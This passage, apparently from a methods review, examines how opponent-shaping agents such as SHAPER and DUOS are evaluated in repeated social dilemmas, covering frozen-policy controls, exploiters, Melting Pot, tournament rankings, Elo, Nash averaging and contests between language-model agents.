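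Deng and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, no player can average more than the Stackelberg value if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions. In Matching Pennies this limit is zero, but SHAPER averaged 0.9 per round against a PPO learner, so the learner's regret was at least 0.9 per round over the period measured.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner scores at least 1 point less in a round by cooperating than by defecting against the same move. A learner whose average regret tends to zero must therefore eventually defect in almost every round, so no strategy can average more than 1 against it in the long run. Even tit-for-tat ends in mutual defection against such a learner. The learner's policy regret is then about 2 per round, because steady cooperation with tit-for-tat would have earned it 3.

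In most shaping experiments, by contrast, the naive learners' gradients reflect how the other player reacts within a match, so they can learn to cooperate against tit-for-tat. A result against one kind of learner may therefore not hold against another, even in the same game.

The choice of learning algorithm also matters in larger games. Some no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the highest cumulative payoff. In some games where such a learner has three or more actions, its opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value by steering those payoffs. The opponent cannot exceed that value if the learner also has no swap regret, meaning it could not have gained much by replacing one action with another every time it played the first.

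### A frozen agent against a learning opponent

Lee and colleagues froze a policy to find out why a naive learner cooperated with DUOS, their method for learning an update rule. Normally, DUOS changed its policy after each of 50 matches. In the control, the researchers used the policy DUOS had reached in match 50, unchanged, from match 1 against the same learner with the same starting policy. The paper's main text can be read to mean that the frozen policy came from the first match, but the supplement makes clear that it came from the last.

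| Prisoner's Dilemma | DUOS keeps adapting | Final DUOS policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last match | 4.387 | 1.371 |
| DUOS's reward per round, all matches | 3.961 | 1.421 |
| Learner's reward per round, all matches | 0.900 | 1.145 |

Five training seeds are enough here, because the 95% interval for the fall in cooperation is 75 to 82 percentage points. The final policy did not produce the learner's cooperation by itself. By the end of a lifetime, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, which gives a new learner little reason to cooperate. The final policy's average payoff of 1.42 is close to what always-defect would earn against a learner that switched to defection after five matches.

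The control does not rule out that another fixed policy, such as tit-for-tat or the one DUOS had reached by match 10 or 25, would have kept the learner cooperating. It also does not show whether DUOS responds to the particular learner it meets. To test that, researchers could record the sequence of DUOS's policies in one lifetime and replay it against learners with other starting policies. If those learners cooperated just as much, a fixed schedule would be enough.

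The average rewards also imply that the learner cooperated in 78 to 87% of all rounds while DUOS was adapting. If it had defected in every round against the same moves by DUOS, it would have earned 0.8 to 1.1 points more per round. DUOS therefore succeeded against a learner that had large regret over 50 matches, which a no-regret algorithm could not sustain indefinitely.

Khan and colleagues used a frozen agent to separate the effect of shaping from that of skill. SHAPER has trained for a long time before it meets a newly initialised learner, so it might win simply because it plays better. As a control, they trained two naive learners together, froze one, and trained a new learner against it. In Coin Game, the frozen agent averaged 0.70 per match and the new learner −0.30, a far smaller gap than between SHAPER's 4.63 and its opponent's −3.35. In the Prisoner's Dilemma gridworld, the frozen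 agent earned 6.33 and the new learner 6.96, whereas SHAPER and its opponent both earned more than 21.

When Khan and colleagues extended the Coin Game lifetimes to 5,000 matches, the new learner's average rose from −0.30 to 0.26 against the frozen naive agent but fell against SHAPER. This suggests that practice made up for a skill disadvantage but not for whatever SHAPER was doing. The control would be stronger if the frozen agent collected coins as well as SHAPER, because naive training may have left it slower at collecting them.

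In the Matching Pennies gridworld, the frozen naive agent lost 0.17 per match to the newcomer. A learner can exploit any predictable bias in a fixed policy, so an agent without memory can at best break even in this game. SHAPER gained 0.14 with its parameters frozen because its memory let it change its play as the learner adapted.

A competent frozen player can also stop a beginner from learning at all. In an early version of Coin Game, Khan and colleagues found that trained agents collected the coins before a new learner could reach them, so the learner received too few rewards to learn from. Its low return looked like the result of successful shaping, but the trained agent only had to reach the coins first.

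The researchers solved this by changing each agent's observation so that it always sees itself at the centre of the board. They then trained new learners against a frozen naive agent and two kinds of scripted player that head greedily for coins. In each case the learner came to collect about as many coins per match as its opponent. Counting coins is enough to distinguish a learner that has learned to give way from one that has never learned to play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma gridworld, SHAPER's opponent collected about 2.0 coins, compared with 1.5 for each of two independent learners, so SHAPER had not prevented it from collecting coins.

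### An opponent that stops learning

Khan and colleagues also ran a hard-stop test, in which the opponent freezes partway through a lifetime. A naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma updated for two matches and then stopped, which had never happened during the shaper's training. Once the opponent stops learning, the shaper can no longer change its policy and does best by playing a best response to it. A shaper that kept trying to teach the opponent to cooperate later would gain nothing from it.

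After its opponents stopped learning, SHAPER switched to defecting against those frozen as defectors and exploiting those frozen as cooperators. The Good Shepherd, which has no memory, kept using the strategy it had learned for shaping. In a related comparison, SHAPER averaged −0.8 per round and its opponent −2.0. When the researchers cleared SHAPER's memory between matches, it averaged −1.25 and its opponent −1.75.

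These averages do not quite fit the description of the behaviour. With these payoffs, a player's average return is −2, plus twice the other player's cooperation rate, minus its own. The averages therefore imply that SHAPER cooperated in about 40% of rounds both with and without memory between matches, while its opponent cooperated in about 80% of rounds in one case and 58% in the other. If SHAPER had always defected after the stop, an opponent that cooperated in 80% of rounds would have averaged about −2.8. The averages may cover a different stretch of play from the curves, or some of the benefit may come from how SHAPER treated the learner before it stopped. The paper reports neither the spread of these averages nor the number of seeds behind them.

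The test also stopped the opponent's learning at only one point, after two matches, when its policy is still close to the random one it started with. Stopping it after 10, 25 or 50 matches would show whether SHAPER also detects the change once it has taught the opponent to cooperate. That would be a harder test, because an opponent that has stopped learning may then behave much like one that is still learning but whose policy has stabilized.

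### Two frozen policies

In cross-play, Khan and colleagues matched shapers against each other after training them only against naive learners. Neither side updated its parameters, although SHAPER and M-FOS could still use their memory. The table gives the return per match in the Prisoner's Dilemma gridworld for the agent in each row, averaged over five seeds.

| Agent | Against SHAPER | Against the Good Shepherd | Against M-FOS |
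|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| Good Shepherd | 20.23 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

One could not have predicted these scores from results against learners. The Good Shepherd and M-FOS each earned about 16 against naive learners, but less than 2 against each other. Two Good Shepherd agents earned exactly zero in every seed. Players in this game receive rewards only when they interact, so these two agents probably never interacted. Each may have depended on its partner learning to approach it.

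The ranking also depends on which pairings count. If a method's score includes matches against the same method, M-FOS averages 7.56 and the Good Shepherd 7.38. Without those matches, the Good Shepherd averages 11.07 and M-FOS 3.22. SHAPER comes first either way, but three methods are too few to show that it generally handles unfamiliar partners well. M-FOS is already a difficult partner for it, since their combined score was 12.40, barely more than the combined 11.12 of two naive learners.

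### Unfamiliar fixed partners in Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of test systematically in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They trained groups of agents in 21 games and then placed them with unfamiliar partners in about 85 test scenarios. They had trained the partners in advance and kept every agent's parameters fixed during the tests. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios, where they have to cope with a few unfamiliar partners, and the minority in others, where they have to follow the other agents' conventions.

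High scores in training often did not carry over to play with unfamiliar partners. In Stag Hunt, for example, agents trained on the group's average reward did about as well among themselves as agents trained on their own reward. With unfamiliar partners, the group-reward agents' scores fell closer to those of random play. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. Tests with only their training partners would not have revealed this problem.

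A fixed partner can also test influence within a match if its policy reacts to what other agents do. For Clean Up, another river-cleaning game, the researchers built a partner that cleans only when others are cleaning. An agent can therefore raise its own return by cleaning so that the partner joins in, even though the partner learns nothing. Such partners are good test cases for shapers, but they test only whether an agent can trigger a reaction already built into the partner's policy.

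Leibo and colleagues trained each type of agent only once per game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) increased this to three runs and expanded the collection to over 50 games and 250 scenarios, but the additional scenarios do not make up for so few training runs.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which outside teams competed on four of these games. In the final round, 23 teams faced 51 scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline. The winner used hand-written rules for each game and no learning. Its agents had functions for telling teammates from strangers and for finding the shortest path to a goal.

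The contest ranked teams by the average return of their own agents, and many of the top-ranked teams left the other players with poor returns. In one scenario, two of a team's agents eliminated the only stranger and then divided its territory between them. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and they concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed reporting the strangers' return as a secondary measure.

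The ranking also did not show that the top two teams did very well in some games and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues found little overlap between the teams' confidence intervals, but each team submitted one finished set of agents per game, so the intervals support comparisons of those agents, not of the teams' methods.

The scenarios were not entirely new to the teams either. During a ten-day practice phase, teams received scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios. They never saw the code of the partners in those scenarios, but they could use repeated scores to tune their agents. The organisers also suspected that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended. Reporting results on the other 39 scenarios separately would have given a cleaner test of how the agents handled unfamiliar partners.

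### Exploiters

An exploiter is trained to maximise its return against one fixed policy or learning rule, and can find weaknesses that ready-made opponents might miss. Lee and colleagues trained exploiters against DUOS's update rule. The rule stayed fixed but kept changing DUOS's policy after every match, so the exploiter faced an opponent that was still learning. Unlike ordinary opponents, the exploiter could also read DUOS's current policy before choosing its own.

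The researchers define exploitability as the exploiter's return minus the return of a standard strategy against the same rule. In Matching Pennies, the standard strategy is to choose at random, which earns zero on average, so exploitability is the exploiter's gain per round. The researchers trained each exploiter for 300 iterations, then scored it on 1,024 new lifetimes of 100 matches.

Lee and colleagues also used exploiters to improve DUOS. In each of six rounds, they created a new exploiter, added it to DUOS's opponents and trained DUOS further. In Matching Pennies, exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144 (95% interval for the reduction: 0.171 to 0.292), and it fell in all ten runs (five seeds in each of the two roles). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but the 95% interval ranged from a fall of 0.114 to a rise of 0.057, so the additional training may have had no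 effect there.

An exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If it gains 0.144 per round, then, apart from sampling error, some strategy can gain that much, but the search may have missed a better one. The fall from 0.376 to 0.144 therefore does not prove that the rule became less exploitable, because strong exploiters may only have become harder to find. This matters here because the exploiters in the final test had the same design as those in training. DUOS also did better in Matching Pennies against M-FOS and SHAPER, which come from different training methods, and this is some independent evidence of a real improvement.

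Training an exploiter against frozen policies does not always find the highest possible score. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues trained exploiters directly on the test scenarios to estimate that score, but in some competitive games, agents that had never seen the scenarios did better. The fixed opponents were so strong that an exploiter starting from nothing rarely won and had little to learn from, whereas the other agents had improved alongside opponents of similar skill. Exploiters also fell short in some games that required cooperation, because several of them shared a scenario and each pursued its own reward, which hurt the group.

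In small cases, standard dynamic programming can compute the best strategy exactly. If a frozen policy depends only on the last round of a matrix game, its opponent faces a decision problem with five situations: the start of a match and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For example, the best reply to tit-for-tat in a 20-round match with the payoffs above is to cooperate for 19 rounds and defect in the last, which averages 3.1 per round. No strategy can average more against tit-for-tat, so here the figure is also an upper bound.

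Finding the best play against a learning rule is a much larger problem, because each move also affects the opponent's later policies. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best play against mean-based learners. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) have since studied how hard such problems are. Where no exact solution is available, researchers can train several exploiters with different algorithms and starting points, increase the training until the gains level off, and report the highest return any of them reached.

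Low exploitability is also not always desirable in a mixed-motive game. Lee and colleagues compared two DUOS rules in Chicken. The one trained on Chicken had an exploitability of 0.885, and the one trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma had an exploitability of 0.020. But when M-FOS went straight, the Chicken-trained rule swerved and averaged 0.98 per round, while the other held its course, mostly crashed and averaged 0.11. Exploitability measures what the exploiter gains, and in Chicken an opponent can gain from a player's swerving even when swerving is that player's best reply.

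### When a frozen test is the right one

A frozen opponent needs no training during the test, so a researcher can run many more matches. Other groups can also repeat the test with the same opponents, whereas a learning opponent may behave differently after a small change to its settings or software.

Experiments with frozen policies also match some real uses. If a developer releases an agent with fixed parameters, and it will meet other agents with fixed parameters, a test between frozen policies measures what will happen. The post-training games between Garcia Segura and colleagues' language models are such a test. If people or learning programs will adapt to the released agent, the agent should stay frozen in the test while its opponents learn. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that has to share the road with human drivers and competitors' cars.

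Training a new agent against a frozen policy can support several claims, but each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Some opponent can earn at least x against this policy | One trained opponent, scored on new matches |
| No opponent can earn more than x against it | An exact calculation of the best reply |
| Learners end up cooperating with this policy | Several new learners, trained until their behaviour settles |
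| The new agent also plays well against others | Opponents that took no part in its training |
| The new agent can steer a learner | A test in which the opponent keeps learning |

For the claim about learners, the researcher should also check that each learner has mastered the game's basic skills, as Khan and colleagues did by counting coins.

Testing only against training opponents can favor a method that does worse against unfamiliar ones. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite programs that play capture-the-flag, a competitive game. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an existing method that improved its programs against a fixed set of opponents, with their own method, which kept adding its best programs to the set. Over three runs of each, ShinkaEvolve won 78% of games against the training opponents, and the new method won roughly 74%. Against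 five unfamiliar opponents, ShinkaEvolve won only 34%, while the new method won 62%.

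## Tournaments, win rates and average returns

In a round-robin tournament, every entrant plays every other. The organisers can rank entrants by win rate, the share of pairings in which an entrant earns more than its opponent, or by average return. In a mixed-motive game the two rankings can be nearly opposite. For two players with returns V₁ and V₂,

V₁ = (V₁ + V₂)/2 + (V₁ − V₂)/2

so a player's return is half of what the pair earns together plus half of its margin over the other player. A win rate records only whether the margin is positive.

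### Tit-for-tat and extortion

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and ranked the programs by total score. Tit-for-tat came first in two such tournaments, and Lee and colleagues note that it never outscored its opponent in an individual match.

Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match. It defects only in the round after its opponent has defected, so it defects exactly as often as its opponent, or one time fewer if the opponent defects in the last round. Axelrod used the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier examples, so tit-for-tat either ties each match or loses it by 5 points. It won the tournaments because so many of its ties were at about 3 points per round, while more aggressive programs drew each other into mutual defection.

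William Press and Freeman Dyson described the opposite case in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). Their extortion strategies never lose a long match. With Axelrod's payoffs, one of them chooses its next move like this:

| Last round (extorter, opponent) | Payoffs | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last move | (Own payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) |
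|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows changes in cooperation, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate cannot keep rising or falling. The last column is 26 times the fourth, so it averages zero too. Whatever the opponent does, the extorter's average return therefore exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 per round and the extorter 3.73.

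Against tit-for-tat or another extorter, however, both players end up at 1. In a three-way tournament with long matches, the extorter therefore does well only against the player that always cooperates:

| Player | Against extorter | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter | – | 1.00 | 3.73 | 2.36 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | – | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Always-cooperate | 1.91 | 3.00 | – | 2.45 |

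The extorter is unbeaten but comes second to a player that wins no matches. If a second copy of tit-for-tat enters, the extorter remains unbeaten, but its mean falls to 1.91 and it comes last.

### DUOS in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lee and colleagues ran one tournament per game and published the return of every entrant against every other. Among the entrants, LOLA-OM is LOLA with a model of the opponent fitted to the opponent's observed actions, and POLA-OM adds the same kind of model to POLA, a successor of LOLA. M-FOS-H observes the moves of the previous match instead of the opponent's policy. Reciprocator gives its agent extra reward for reciprocating the other player's influence. The table lists the Prisoner's Dilemma entrants by average return, excluding matches between copies of the same method.

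| Method | Own return | Opponents' return | Pairings won, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.85 | 2 |
| LOLA-OM | 1.96 | 1.93 | 3 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 1.61 | 5 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.35 | 8 |
| POLA-OM | 1.79 | 1.33 | 4, one tied |
| M-FOS-H | 1.73 | 1.39 | 7 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 2.39 | 0 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | 3.03 | 1 |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | 1.46 | 5, one tied |

DUOS came first although it won only two pairings, against the naive learner (3.96 to 0.90) and Reciprocator (2.53 to 1.82). M-FOS won every pairing but came fourth, and COALA-PG won five but came last.

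DUOS earned more than M-FOS against some opponents even though it lost to them. M-FOS beat LOLA-OM by 1.66 to 1.53. DUOS lost to LOLA-OM by 2.58 to 2.76, but earned 0.92 more per round than M-FOS had, because DUOS and LOLA-OM cooperated much more often than M-FOS and LOLA-OM did. DUOS also lost to M-FOS-H, SHAPER and COALA-PG, but earned 0.36 to 0.78 more against them than M-FOS did.

DUOS still ranks first if we drop the naive learner, or any other single opponent, from the averages, and against the naive learner it earned almost the same as M-FOS. DUOS earned its 3.96 against a naive learner that took larger steps than any it had trained against, so its success did not depend on the learning speeds used in its training.

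A win rate also gives a negligible margin the same weight as a large one. DUOS lost to COALA-PG with a score of 1.61 against 1.62, and it came out ahead in two of its five training seeds. In its other five losses, DUOS trailed by 0.18 to 0.27 and was behind in every seed.

### DUOS in Stag Hunt

The pattern reverses in Stag Hunt. DUOS used the rule it had learned on the Prisoner's Dilemma and won all six of its pairings, but its average return of 3.42 ranked fifth of seven. M-FOS ranked first with 3.67 without winning a pairing, though it tied with SHAPER to two decimals.

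Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each. The only way to outscore a partner is to hunt hare while the partner hunts stag, which scores 3 against 0. In each such round, the hare hunter gets 1 point less than if both had hunted stag, and the stag hunter gets 4 less. M-FOS and the naive learner earned 3.93 and 3.94 when they played each other, close to the maximum. DUOS beat the same learner by 3.36 to 2.49 but earned 0.57 less than M-FOS did.

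Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on Stag Hunt itself. In a field without SHAPER, its average return was 0.25 higher than that of the version trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it ranked second instead of fourth, although its margin over M-FOS was smaller (0.02 instead of 0.14).

### How the entrants change the ranking

Average return avoids these problems, but it depends on who else enters. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to the Chicken tournament after computing the first scores. The returns in the existing pairings stayed the same, yet the order changed:

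| Method | Mean without SHAPER (rank) | Return against SHAPER | Mean with SHAPER (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 1.70 (3) | 0.82 | 1.56 (1) |
| Naive learner | 1.64 (4) | 0.98 | 1.53 (2) |
| DUOS | 1.81 (1) | 0.07 | 1.52 (3) |
| LOLA-OM | 1.78 (2) | 0.06 | 1.49 (4) |
| SHAPER | – | – | 1.35 (5) |
| POLA-OM | 1.60 (5) | 0.03 | 1.34 (6) |
| M-FOS | 1.60 (6) | 0.06 | 1.34 (7) |

SHAPER almost always drives straight. Against it, the naive learner swerves and collects nearly 1 point per round, while DUOS also drives straight and crashes. Adding one opponent of this kind moved DUOS from first to third and the naive learner from fourth to second, because the top four were close together.

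A rule's rank can fall while its return rises. In the field without SHAPER, a DUOS rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 1.81 and ranked first, while one trained on Chicken averaged 2.11 but ranked third. The Chicken-trained rule swerved when others drove straight, which raised its own return but raised the returns of M-FOS and POLA-OM more, from 1.60 to 2.31 and 2.20 respectively.

Averaging equally over entrants means assuming that an agent will meet each of them equally often. M-FOS and M-FOS-H are two versions of one method, so the Prisoner's Dilemma average counts M-FOS-like opponents twice. Leaving out matches between copies of the same agent is also a choice. DUOS earned 2.93 against copies of itself, which matters if many people adopt the same method.

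### Normalised scores and their intervals

To combine games with different payoffs, Lee and colleagues rescaled each game's scores so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1:

n = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

They then averaged over the five games. DUOS came first with 0.815, followed by SHAPER with 0.713, M-FOS with 0.614 and the naive learner with 0.391. They ranked only these four, because the other methods did not play every game.

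Under this formula, each score depends on two other entrants. When SHAPER joined the Chicken field, the naive learner's average return fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its normalised score rose from 0.20 to 0.87. The formula also weights games unequally. Payoffs in both Chicken and Stag Hunt run from 0 to 4, but the gap between the best and worst entrants was 0.22 per round in Chicken and 0.92 in Stag Hunt, so a gain of 0.1 per round counts about four times as much in Chicken as in Stag Hunt.

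The overall ranking turns out to depend on a single weak entrant. The published pairings make it possible to recompute every score as if Reciprocator had never entered:

| Game | DUOS, full field | DUOS, without Reciprocator | SHAPER, full field | SHAPER, without Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
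| Chicken | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Coin Game | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

SHAPER now comes first. Most of the change comes from Stag Hunt, where Reciprocator scored 2.76 and every other entrant scored at least 3.34. Reciprocator's low score made the others all look fairly good. Without Reciprocator, DUOS has the lowest score of the six remaining entrants, just below the naive learner, and gets 0.

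Lee and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.85 for DUOS's overall score, computed by resampling each trained method's training seeds 2,000 times and repeating the whole calculation, including the rescaling. The interval therefore covers variation between training runs, as far as three to five seeds can show it. It omits variation between lifetimes, but this has little effect because two methods with five seeds each met in 3,200 lifetimes. The interval also omits the choice of entrants, which can change the score much more. Removing Reciprocator gives DUOS a score of 0.64, far below the interval. Even adding SHAPER to Chicken and Stag Hunt had lowered DUOS's score from 0.862, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.88, to 0.815.

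If scores are rescaled by the lowest and highest payoffs possible under each game's rules, the scale no longer depends on the best and worst entrants. DUOS then averages 0.552 and SHAPER 0.546 over the four matrix games, or 0.545 and 0.528 without Reciprocator. DUOS leads in both cases, but by much less than under the published normalisation, which gives 0.849 and 0.641 for these games. The averages still depend on which entrants play, so a paper should publish the full table of pairings, as this one did, and report how the ranking changes when each entrant is left out.

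### Average return and worst case

An agent's average return can hide a very bad result against one opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses two measures. It evaluates agents in 1,000-round matches against a population of 43 programs from two contests held in the early 2000s, some of them deliberately weak. An agent's population return is its average return against a program drawn at random. Its within-population exploitability is the highest average return that any of the 43 programs gets against it. The aggregate score is the population return minus the within-population exploitability.

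| Player | Population return | Exploitability | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocainebot | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 | 121 |
| Uniformly random play | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

Greenberg and Iocainebot won the original contests. PopRL, which learned by playing against the population, earned slightly more than Iocainebot on average but lost more to its worst opponent. Phasenbott has a good average but loses heavily to one program. Random play, the equilibrium strategy, breaks even on average against every opponent, so it cannot profit from weak ones. Its loss of 9 is noise from taking a maximum over 43 estimates.

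The worst case covers only the opponents in the pool. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each program and took the best learner's result. On average, the pool of 43 programs revealed 75% as much exploitability as those learners did.

This score needs to be changed for mixed-motive games. Lanctot and colleagues measure exploitability by the opponent's return, which in rock-paper-scissors is the agent's loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Lee and colleagues, LOLA-OM earned the most of any opponent against DUOS, with 2.76. Under the original definition, this pairing would count as DUOS's greatest weakness, although it was DUOS's second-best. The agent's own lowest return is a better number to report alongside its average. In Chicken, the naive learner and DUOS have almost equal averages, but their lowest returns are 0.98 and 0.07.

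### Elo, TrueSkill and Nash averaging

Rating systems turn match results into one number per player. Elo, which comes from chess, predicts that player i beats player j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. After each match, the winner gains a fixed step, often 16 or 32 points, multiplied by the difference between the actual result (1 for a win) and the prediction. TrueSkill describes each player's skill by a normal distribution instead, with a mean and an uncertainty that shrinks as results come in. It can also handle teams and matches with more than two players.

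Rating systems such as Elo assume that skill is a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a counterexample among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second version beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

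Copies of a player also distort ratings. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. In log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, each win counts as +4.6 and each loss as −4.6, so all three players average zero. If C is entered twice, B beats both copies and A loses to both. B's average then rises to +1.15 and A's falls to −1.15, even though no player has changed how it plays.

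Nash averaging, the remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, chooses the weights of the opponents by solving a game:

1. Put the log-odds of every pairing in a table A, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image.
2. Let two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents, with the payoff being the expected log-odds that one mixture beats the other.
3. Find the equilibrium mixture p. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
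4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture, A·p.

In the example with two copies of C, the mixture gives 1/3 to A, 1/3 to B and 1/6 to each copy. All four agents score zero, as they should. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used the method to choose test opponents from ten trained football teams. The method gave weight to three of them, each with a different style of play.

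Balduzzi and colleagues note that the result is only as good as the pool of agents, that the user gives up control over which opponents matter, and that the weights can change abruptly. In one of their three-agent examples, a tiny change in the table moves all the weight to one agent and drops another's score from 0 to −1.5. With three to five training runs behind each entry, sampling error alone could cause such a change. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also reports counter-intuitive effects of ignoring copies.

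The greater difficulty for mixed-motive games is that Nash averaging works on wins or margins. In Lee and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, subtracting the opponent's return from each player's return gives a table of margins. M-FOS has a positive margin over every other method, so the equilibrium puts all the weight on M-FOS, and each method's score is its margin against M-FOS. DUOS has the highest average return but ranks seventh of nine by this score. In Stag Hunt, where DUOS won every pairing, Nash averaging ranks it first.

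Elo and TrueSkill also have this problem when a "win" means outscoring the opponent. A match counts as a draw whether both players cooperate throughout or both defect throughout.

### Contests between language-model agents

The Concordia contest of 2024 tested language-model agents in text-based social situations such as haggling, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents used the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

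The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for both sides. They rescaled scores by each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, which don't depend on the other entries, and the average rescaled score was 0.43. Random settings made raw scores hard to compare, so the organisers ranked the agents mainly by Elo. In the first stage, the agents played with characters that the organisers had written, so a win presumably meant scoring higher than another entry in the same kind of situation. Using Elo this way is safer than rewarding an agent for outscoring its partner. The ratings closely matched the ranking by average score.

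Six agents, including a baseline from the organisers, then played with one another, and the order changed:

| Agent | Elo among 26 entries (rank) | Elo among the final six (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
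| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) |

The first-stage leader came last. It had been only 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, or a 53% chance of winning a single comparison, so the first stage had barely separated them. The change of partners may also have mattered, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Smith and colleagues also applied voting rules, which combine many rankings into one. The eventual winner ranked second of the 26 entries under one rule, eighth under another and thirteenth under an experimental one. Among the final six, three voting rules gave the same top three as Elo but ranked in2ai_megamind fourth.

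*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a larger contest, with 944 agents from 76 teams and four games. One game is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which players talk before each round and then choose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. Points accumulate over the match, but the final reward is +1 for whoever has the most points, including anyone tied for the most, and −1 for everyone else.

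This rule turns a mixed-motive game into a contest for first place. The three players tie and get +1 each whether they all cooperate throughout or all defect throughout. A player who finishes one point behind the leader gets −1, however many points the group has earned. One team reported that its trained agents had collapsed into constant defection, which this reward does not penalize when everyone does it.

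The organisers compared TrueSkill ratings with cumulative reward and found that they could rank agents differently. Neither measure includes the points scored in the dilemma, because the cumulative reward only adds up the +1s and −1s. The organisers call the dilemma's leaderboard relatively interpretable because no match ended in an error, but a lack of errors doesn't show that the score reflects cooperation. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, errors were so common that agents could rise in the rankings by staying in the game until an opponent made one. The top-ranked small-model agent made an error in 4 of its 130 matches, while an opponent made an error in 129 of them.

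The organisers released a frozen pool of strong, reliable entries, with three for the dilemma and two other games and four for Secret Mafia, so that agents tested months apart would face the same opponents. A live leaderboard cannot offer this. The pool's ratings stay fixed, and only the new agent's rating changes. But three opponents chosen for winning are a narrow sample of possible partners, and developers can tune an agent to beat them. The protocol includes 36 matches of the dilemma. An agent that wins 18 of them has a 95% Wilson interval of 34% to 66% for its win rate. Recording the points as well would take no extra work and would show whether a new agent wins by raising its own total or by lowering everyone else's.

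### When to use a win rate

A win rate is the right measure when the players' goal is to win. In chess or capture-the-flag, the outcome is the reward. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and there are no draws, an agent with win rate w has an average return of 2w − 1, so both measures rank agents the same way. A win rate is also right where only relative position matters, as when several firms bid for one contract.

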